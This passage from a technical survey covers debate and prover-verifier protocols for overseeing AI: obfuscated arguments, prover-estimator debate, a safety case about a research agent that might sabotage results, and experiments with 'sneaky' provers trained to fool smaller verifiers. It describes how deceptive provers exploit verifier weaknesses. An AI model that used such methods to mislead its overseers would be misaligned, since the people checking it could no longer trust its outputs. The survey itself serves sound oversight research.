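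Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are so much harder to find than errors in the proof behind the quick test. The arguments about physics were harder to deal with. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many plausible but false subclaims to build on.

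An honest argument may also be long, and a single error may be enough to invalidate it. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it must contain a mistake without saying where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater considers sound and the other insists is flawed. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

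The rules must specify who loses when nobody can find a flaw. If Alice wins unless Bob finds an error, she can get false claims accepted by obfuscating. But Bob can defeat any long argument, even a correct one, if he can win just by insisting that it contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano saw no way to tell an obfuscated false argument from a correct one except by checking enough steps to rule out an error. They concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, an overseer can trust only claims in the class MA, those for which Merlin can write out a proof that Arthur checks using coin tosses. This is far less than the PSPACE of the original proposal.

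### Making the prover find the error

In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if nobody can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, a July 2026 revision that corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Bob, now called the estimator, no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

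1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob estimates the probability that it is true. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they are related. For example, he can say that exactly one of the ten is false.
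4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the claim Alice has just split. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in the same proportion.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between this judgement and Bob's estimate, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

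Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise from round to round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, so each is 90 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten the human judge finds it true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

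Bob only had to be accurate about his own uncertainty, so he did not have to find the false subclaim. Alice had to show where he was wrong, but she could not. In legal terms, this returns the burden of persuasion to the party making the claim.

An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is stable at every split. Here d is the number of levels and ρ measures stability. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability does not help her win with a false claim.

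This soundness guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate in two ways. First, it holds on average over many questions, so a particular false claim may still succeed. Second, it guarantees only that a good Bob exists for each Alice, whereas the 2023 definition requires one honest Bob who can handle every Alice. The recommended schedule therefore trains Bob several times for each time it trains Alice, so that he can adapt to her latest strategy.

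The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and puts an upper limit on the computation he needs, but training has to find him. The limit includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten.

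### What stability excludes

An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer flips with probability at most ε, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρ times ε, even if the flips are coordinated. The original preprint defined this condition using the conditional probability of each subclaim given others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors, found that the theorem failed with this definition. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

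The revision gives the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, a critic must discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the critic chooses these at random, each favourable study flips with probability 1/4 and the conclusion flips with certainty, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a contract passes only when all 10,000 clauses are acceptable, flipping one clause at random always flips the conclusion. Each clause flips with probability 1/10,000, so ρ is 10,000.

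An honest Alice can lose with an unstable argument. Suppose her claim is true and depends on 1,000 bottom-level claims, which she reaches by splitting each claim into ten at three successive levels. Bob falsely says that exactly one of the 1,000 is wrong and that he does not know which. His estimates are consistent at every level, and he gives each bottom-level claim a probability of 99.9 per cent. When the human judge confirms the one Alice has picked, she gains 0.001. If the designers set ρ to 4, a stable argument would have earned her at least 1/256, about four times as much. If Bob had been right, she would have averaged zero. Telling 0.001 from zero would take on the order of a thousand debates or more, so the judge could check all 1,000 claims directly with about the same effort or less.

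Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it, because the protocol cannot distinguish those arguments from false ones. She needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to prefer it. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The revision therefore suggests having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for subclaims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

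A claim and its denial can differ greatly in stability. If the contract contains a bad clause, Alice can argue that the contract is unacceptable by pointing to that clause. No error about the other 9,999 would matter, so ρ is only 1. An overseer using this protocol will therefore find it easier to get a true warning accepted than a true assurance that nothing is wrong.

### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the original version on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Beth Barnes praised the technical work there, but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. When Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether she had already thought that they threatened only completeness, Barnes replied that she "was always thinking this was a completeness problem".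 The problem in the 2020 post was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The post had not claimed that soundness was out of reach, since a protocol can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in that post.

Irving had agreed with her first comment. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to detect obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to reveal the problem. According to the announcement, the work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

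Barnes is right that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. The protocol is sound and also guarantees that stable true arguments succeed. How useful that guarantee is depends on how many important true claims have such arguments, which we cannot settle with a theorem. Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Debaters may usually be able to find a short and stable argument for what they know, although she thinks it is easy to come up with exceptions. Alternatively, somebody may design a protocol that detects when the debaters would have known where to look for a flaw if there were one. An honest debater could then win with a long proof in which every step matters.

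### Provers of equal ability

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes Alice and Bob have similar abilities and can use the same methods. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways that Bob cannot counter. Irving summed up the requirement as "B knows what A knows". To meet it, he suggested using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's context or reasoning.

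Doubly-efficient debate does not need this assumption. Because Alice writes out everything, Bob can check her work in polynomial time even if she has unlimited computing power. When she writes out only a small part of her argument, his chances of catching an error depend on how his abilities compare with hers. Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but they are also more likely to share blind spots.

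### A safety case in which some questions get no answer

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show to rely on such a protocol. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it during use.

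In the sketch, an unstable query gets no answer, so instability does not lead to false outputs. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is not very useful if a large share of the relevant queries are unstable. They give no evidence that instability would be rare, and leave the box for that evidence blank.

If the company's staff ask whether an experiment is safe and get "no answer" instead of "rejected", they still have to decide whether to run it, and the company's policy for such cases is the real default outcome. If that policy were to go ahead, a protocol designed to avoid false acceptances would let unproved claims of safety through.

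The sketch seeks only a low error rate from the agent, in a setting where a few errors cannot do serious harm. This suits a theorem that guarantees soundness only on average. The company checks research papers more strictly, debating each one several times and using it only if it passes every time. This lowers the chance of accepting a false result but raises the chance of rejecting a good one. A good paper with a 95 per cent chance of passing each debate would pass all of ten independent debates only about 60 per cent of the time.

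Two other assumptions matter as much as stability. The human judgements must be free of large systematic errors, and the agent must not deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument of this kind.

### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the stability requirement part of the debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either pick a subclaim on which to continue or show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once.

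If the argument is stable enough, Bob does not need to know where the lie is. Suppose that Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, which needs a majority of 50. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26 per cent chance of hitting a lie. Had she claimed only 50 papers, a single lie could be enough and his chance could be as low as 2 per cent. If every level of a three-level debate has the same margin, the figures are:

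| Papers that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | ρ | Chance that Bob catches a false claim in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | At least 1 in 8 |
| 66 | 3.9 | At least 1 in 59 |
| 55 | 9.2 | At least 1 in 770 |
| 50 | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |

The rules set a maximum for ρ. With a maximum of 4 and three levels, about 290 debates give Bob a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie. If he never catches one, the claim stands, so again his failure to find a flaw counts in Alice's favour. This helps her only if random searching would probably have exposed a lie in her argument.

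This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but restores the stronger guarantees of the 2023 definition. Completeness and soundness hold for each individual question, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also show that ρ is closely related to the robustness condition Chen and colleagues imposed on single-prover proofs, since a verdict that survives changes to a fraction ε of the answers has a ρ of at most about 1/ε.

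The revised prover-estimator paper had left open whether a debate needs stability. Li and colleagues address this question for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. They prove that if the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw with reasonable probability. For a claim that depends on every one of 99 subclaims at each of three levels, that is about 970,000 queries, as many as there are claims at the bottom. Better rules for debaters cannot reduce this number. To accept such claims with fewer queries, a designer has to assume something about how human judgements relate to one another, as Chen and colleagues did when they assumed that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle's answers.

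## Game-theoretic analysis of provers and verifiers that are trained

In most of the theorems so far, the verifier is a program that somebody wrote, and its soundness follows from what the program does. In prover-verifier training, the verifier is usually a neural network that has learned from examples which claims to accept, and nobody can tell from its parameters whether it is sound. Theorists have therefore studied how to reward the prover and verifier networks so that false claims fail and true ones pass at equilibrium, when neither network can gain by changing its strategy.

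### Paying the prover for a "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic game. The prover sees a claim and sends one message. The verifier reads the message and as much of the claim as it can process, then gives a probability that the claim is true. Training rewards the verifier for giving the correct answer a high probability, and rewards the prover when the verifier gives "yes" a high probability, whether or not the claim is true. The two therefore cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones, without the prover being told when to be honest.

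Anil and colleagues translate completeness and soundness into terms from machine learning. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. They require that perfect recall be possible, meaning that some prover can get every true claim accepted, and that perfect precision be guaranteed, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted. The 1985 definition likewise requires completeness for some prover and soundness against every prover.

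### Who commits first

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. The first player chooses a strategy knowing that the second will respond with whatever strategy is best for the second player. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium and the first player the leader.

A small example from Anil and colleagues shows the difference. The claim is that a hidden bit is 1, which is true half the time. The prover sees the bit and can either reveal it or always send a blank message. It cannot send a false proof. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the verifier can be completely certain, some penalties are infinite, so suppose that its probabilities have to stay between 1 and 99 per cent. The prover's average penalty, in bits, is then:

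| | Prover reveals the bit | Prover sends a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Prover commits first, and the verifier adapts | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Verifier commits first to accepting only a proof | 3.3 | 6.6 |

If the prover commits first to sending blanks, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 50 per cent. The prover prefers this to revealing the bit, which would lead the verifier to answer with a near-certain "no" half the time. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns to ignore it. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

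If the verifier commits to its strategy first, it can treat a blank message as a "no". The prover then does better by revealing the bit, because it wins when the claim is true. The verifier cannot set this default if it has to adapt to a prover that is already sending blanks.

The damage in the first row depends on the logarithmic penalty. A prover rewarded with the probability of "yes" would average about one half whether or not it revealed the bit, so it would have no reason to prefer blanks. Committing first would still help under this reward, because the prover would gain by revealing the bit to a verifier that rejects blanks.

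The verifier must also choose its strategy before it sees the claim. Otherwise it could pick the rule "always say yes" for a true claim and "always say no" for a false one, without learning to check either. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play. In the two where the verifier commits first and sees the claim afterwards, reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. If the players choose simultaneously, before either sees the claim, a good protocol is an equilibrium. But there is also an equilibrium in which the prover sends nothing useful and the verifier ignores its messages, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

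In an interactive proof, the verifier commits to a strategy first, because soundness means that a fixed verifier withstands every prover. In training, neither network commits, but a designer can imitate this order by letting the prover adapt almost fully between changes to the verifier. Anil and colleagues mostly searched for simultaneous equilibria, which take less computation to find, and then tested whether the resulting verifier held up against a better prover.

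The theorem also assumes that some setting of the network's weights would make it a perfect verifier. If none does, training has to trade false acceptances against false rejections.

### When some error is unavoidable

The original game measures each player's success on average over the claims it sees. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that this breaks the link between equilibria and proof systems once the verifier can make errors. Suppose a verifier can use one of two rules. The first is right about common claims but always wrong about a rare 1 per cent, which includes both true and false claims. The second errs 40 per cent of the time on every claim, independently each time. Training on averages favours the first rule, because its average error is only 1 per cent. But under that rule, a prover with a false claim from the rare 1 per cent always succeeds,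 however many times the exchange is repeated. Repetition does help with the second rule, because its errors are independent.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the averages with worst cases. Let c be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and s its highest on any false claim. The verifier tries to minimize c + s, while the prover tries to minimize c − s by getting both true and false claims accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier as leader. Their game also lets the verifier ask several rounds of questions, so it covers all of PSPACE when the prover is unlimited, while the one-message game with a perfect verifier covers only NP.

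"Valid" is a weak requirement here. It means c + s is below 1, so a verifier that rejects 40 per cent of true claims and accepts 50 per cent of false ones qualifies. The theorem's tolerance for an approximate equilibrium is wide enough to include such verifiers. The verifier's objective also weights the two errors equally. An overseer who considers false acceptance ten times as harmful as false rejection would have to change the objective, for example to c + 10s.

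Finding the worst case is difficult because training covers only a sample of claims. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the claims on which the verifier does worst, but they did not use one in their experiments. In their larger experiment, GPT-4o models acted as provers, and verifiers using the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug inserted by a model. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test item ten times and counted the items that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the lone verifier, but ten attempts by one trained prover cover far less than a search over all provers would.

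The experiment also showed how training itself can cause false rejections. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier only on exchanges it had judged correctly. The lone verifier and the one judging debates started out rejecting most programs, so most of their correct judgements were rejections, and training on these made them reject even more. The researchers countered this by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in some exchanges. This improved every protocol on the ten-attempt measure, but its effect on average accuracy was small and mixed.

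### Provers that write their own solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the game to language models that solve problems. The prover writes a solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Because the prover now chooses what to claim, a prover rewarded only for acceptance might rarely produce the convincing errors that the verifier needs for training. Kirchner and colleagues therefore tell the prover either to be "helpful" and write correct solutions, or to be "sneaky" and write incorrect ones that look correct.

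The verifier's reward is the negative of its average classification loss, with half the weight on helpful solutions and half on sneaky ones. The prover's reward has to meet two conditions:

- A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score from the verifier earns more.

Suppose a sneaky prover can write a correct solution that would score 0.9 or either of two incorrect solutions, which would score 0.6 and 0.2. Its reward is highest for the incorrect solution that scores 0.6 and lowest for the correct one. A helpful prover with the same options gets the highest reward for the correct solution.

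By Theorem 1 of the paper, the players are at an equilibrium of this game with the verifier as leader if and only if their protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model class as the helpful one.

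This definition of completeness is stricter than the usual one because it requires the prover to find the answer as well as justify it. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong and the verifier correctly rejects its solution, completeness still fails.

The definition of soundness is weaker than the usual one because it covers only provers in the same model class. The theorem removes this limit by assuming that the class contains every deterministic function from problems to solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not meet this assumption, since their outputs are partly random and they can compute only some of these functions. For a real model class, soundness would cover only provers of a similar size, architecture and training. An overseer who used the verifier to check a much stronger model would have no guarantee of soundness, even if training had reached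 a perfect equilibrium.

Both rewards also require known correct answers, which are available for the school mathematics problems in the paper but not for the questions an overseer most needs help with. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, so a "sound" verifier can still accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. Kirchner and colleagues note that training neural networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium efficiently, and in their experiments they look for an approximate one.

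### A verifier that can say "don't know"

Merlin-Arthur classifiers give the verifier a third option, which is to answer "Don't know!". In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the verifier, Arthur, has to classify an image from a small part of it that one of two provers has chosen. Merlin tries to help him, while Morgana tries to make him give the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part.

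The aim is to make Merlin's choices explain the classification. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever the picture contains a boat, and the sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, but a person looking at the selected parts would learn nothing about why. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to show him something that distinguishes the classes.

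Here the completeness error is the share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's help, and the soundness error is the share on which Morgana gets him to name the wrong class. For each error, the theorem uses the rate for the class on which Arthur does worse. "Don't know!" counts as an error with Merlin but not with Morgana, so a cautious Arthur has a lower soundness error but a higher completeness error. The parameter γ, the weight of Morgana's examples in Arthur's training, sets the balance between the two. The designers keep it above one half because they always want good soundness.

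Wäldchen and colleagues measure both errors on test images, so these are averages over data, with no guarantee for any particular image. They then prove a lower limit on how well Merlin's selected parts predict the class. The limit also depends on two quantities that are harder to measure:

- α is Morgana's success rate at finding misleading parts, relative to Merlin's success with the same kinds of parts. If Morgana is weak, a low measured soundness error means little.
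- κ is high if certain parts occur together in a few images of one class but are spread over many images of the other. Merlin can then use uninformative parts as signals, and Morgana can exploit them in only a few images.

For two equally common classes, a completeness error of 5 per cent and a soundness error of 1 per cent, the theorem guarantees a precision of about 94 per cent when κ/α is 1. The guarantee falls to 85 per cent when κ/α is 10 and to 44 per cent when it is 100, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are both moderate, but say they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a low κ. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the lower bound they calculated on this assumption.

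In another test, they trained Arthur to accept only the men in a set of census records, and penalized Merlin for showing him the entry for sex. When they trained without requiring soundness, Merlin showed Arthur the education entry for men and the working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated. When they required soundness, Merlin revealed the entry for sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made him hide it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 per cent. An auditor could use this method to expose a discriminatory hiring system, but would need a Morgana about as capable as the company's Merlin.

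### A fixed verifier and a learned prover

A designer can avoid most of these assumptions by training only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with "self-proving models", which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier in an interactive proof. People write the verifier's program and prove in advance that it is complete and sound.

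The verifier's soundness guarantee, with soundness error s, still holds for every question and every prover, even one that knows the verifier's program. But a trained model will only approximate the honest prover in the completeness condition. Amit and colleagues therefore define a model's verifiability as the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer, averaged over the questions it is likely to face. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly.

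A user who knows only that a model is right 90 per cent of the time cannot tell whether its answer to a particular question is right. With a self-proving model, the user can run the verifier on that answer. If the verifier rejects it, the user can ask again or try another model, although each new attempt adds a chance of up to s that the verifier will accept a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the model supplies the whole numbers −1 and 3. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be greater than 6. A wrong answer always fails one of the two checks, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 12 fails the first check because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails the second because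 no whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3.

They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the false rejections follow from the other two figures:

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct and proved | Correct answers that the verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
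| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Imitation, then reward for acceptance | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

A model trained only to give answers was correct 99.8 per cent of the time, so learning to prove them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. All three self-proving models give the right answer almost equally often but differ greatly in how often they can prove it. The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for computing the proof. The models also proved answers that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

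The reward method does not need example proofs. The model tries to prove its answers, and training reinforces the attempts that the verifier accepts. This took about four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for imitation. The model must also already succeed some of the time, because if every proof fails, there is nothing to reinforce.

Amit and colleagues prove that imitation, given enough examples, produces a model with verifiability of at least 1 − ε on average. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the proof's length and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated failure rate ε requires four times as many. The theorem assumes that the training objective has a single peak that gradual improvement will reach, which is generally untrue of neural networks. It also assumes that the network is capable of proving nearly all its answers. If these assumptions fail, the verifier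 may reject more true answers, but it is no more likely to accept a false one.

The main limitation is that someone must write a sound verifier for each kind of question. This is possible for arithmetic, and in principle for any problem in PSPACE, but nobody knows how to write a verifier that checks whether an essay is fair or a plan is wise. The current method also requires training a separate model for each kind of question.

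### Testing a learned verifier

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether the guarantees in earlier work limit false acceptance for every prover or only an average error over tasks. Self-proving models provide the stronger guarantee because their verifier does not change. Rewarding the prover for acceptance is therefore safe, since a wrong answer earns the reward with probability at most s. If the verifier is a trained network, the same reward encourages the prover to exploit the network's mistakes. The equilibrium theorems show that a perfectly trained verifier would have no mistakes the prover could exploit, but they don't show that any particular verifier has been trained perfectly, so developers have to test its soundness.

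Anil and colleagues tested a trained verifier on one task in which the prover claims that a 100-pixel image contains a blue plus sign, and the verifier can look at only part of the image. After training, they froze the verifier, kept improving the prover against it, and then used an optimizer to search directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier rejected every false claim from the improved prover and about 99 per cent of those backed by optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. These figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point in training when the verifier performed best.

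Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept some false proofs that are hard to find. Kirchner and colleagues say that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers. If 3,000 randomly chosen attacks of one kind fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand attacks of that kind would succeed. But an adversary does not choose its attacks at random, and once it finds a successful attack, it can use that attack every time.

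Soundness can sometimes be proved for small networks after training. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examines small trained blocks in three language models that answer yes-or-no questions about people in a family. The paper proves that none of the 23 blocks that learned the task ever answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", however long the description of the family. The proof assistant Lean has checked nine of the proofs. All of them assume that the language model has passed the facts to the block correctly, which the paper could measure but not prove.

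The same method caught an error that testing had missed. One block answered all 3,000 random test questions correctly when the researchers let it run until its answer settled. But the language model reads the answer before it settles, and at that point the block was wrong about chains as short as four statements.

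## Training experiments

The equilibrium theorems describe a verifier that training has made perfect. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested in practice whether a strong model that learns to convince a small verifier also becomes easier for people to check. It did, although it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to find the right answer.

### Right answers that people cannot check

The researchers first trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

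They then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the model before training. They were slower and made more mistakes on the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones an overseer most needs to check.

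### Alternating rounds

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training a verifier and training a prover. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. The verifier's pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to the standard set and split the total in half, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Each round had two phases:

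1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its examples come from the untrained prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for each attempt, to write solutions that this verifier scores highly. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful and correct or sneaky and wrong.

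Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's stock of examples carries over.

Theorem 1 requires a reward that always favours solutions that fit the prover's role, but training with this kind of reward worked poorly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style without checking the mathematics. The reward that worked best breaks this condition by putting persuasion first. It gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, and correctness mattered only for solutions that scored above average. Under this reward, a very small model could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

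### Attacks on the verifier

To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers to attack the verifier from each round, using three rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4, although the attacks took longer to succeed as the rounds went on.

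These tests cover only three kinds of attack, all by provers from one model family. Two of the attacks counted as successful only if at least 95 per cent of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. By that standard, a prover that fooled the verifier on one problem in ten would have counted as a failed attack.

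Another test is relevant to both kinds of error. The researchers mixed equal numbers of the helpful prover's correct and incorrect solutions and recorded how often the verifier gave its top score to a correct one. It did so more often in later rounds.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover's accuracy is the first evidence on completeness, because the paper's definition requires the prover to find the right answer as well as justify it. Accuracy rose from round to round but stayed below that of the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two figures as 60 and 80 per cent. The difference is a quarter of the other model's accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

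The paper notes that its experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. The prover's working was also its explanation, so making it legible may have restricted how the prover could reason. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would also have given a less accurate but more legible model for comparison.

### What the contractors judged

In the main human trial, 75 contractors judged solutions without scratch paper or a calculator, again with 45 seconds per solution. Nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. Both accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and far more of them were correct.

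The trial provides limited evidence about false acceptance. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the reported accuracy combines the two, so it does not show whether they accepted fewer wrong solutions or rejected fewer right ones. The incorrect solutions were also mistakes by the helpful prover rather than attempts to deceive, so the trial does not show how people judge solutions written to fool them, which an overseer worried about deception needs to know.

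The only evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's errors, but the share fell over the rounds. In one late example, the solution is nearly all sound, but the prover divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concludes that four gallons are needed when three would be enough.

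Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed because the contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. Fatigue would explain part of the decline, while practice would mean that the later solutions were even more deceptive than the figures indicate. In either case, the pilot provides no evidence that people become harder to fool as the small verifier does.

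### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One solution to a problem about a family's ages switched to adding up dollars. A verifier this small may be unable to check the mathematics.

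When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They cannot rule out poor settings as the cause of both failures, because they tuned the mix of training examples for only one verifier size. The human results for the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

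Another experiment dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score. The verifier became more robust to some attacks, but in the pilot, people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could explain it. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions for a smaller verifier and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and is given the true answer so that it can avoid it.

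Their definition of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever the answer is correct. If the solver gets a problem wrong and the verifier rejects the translator's solution, the system has worked as intended. Their theorem guarantees that, at equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier judges them correctly, however often the solver is wrong.

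Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

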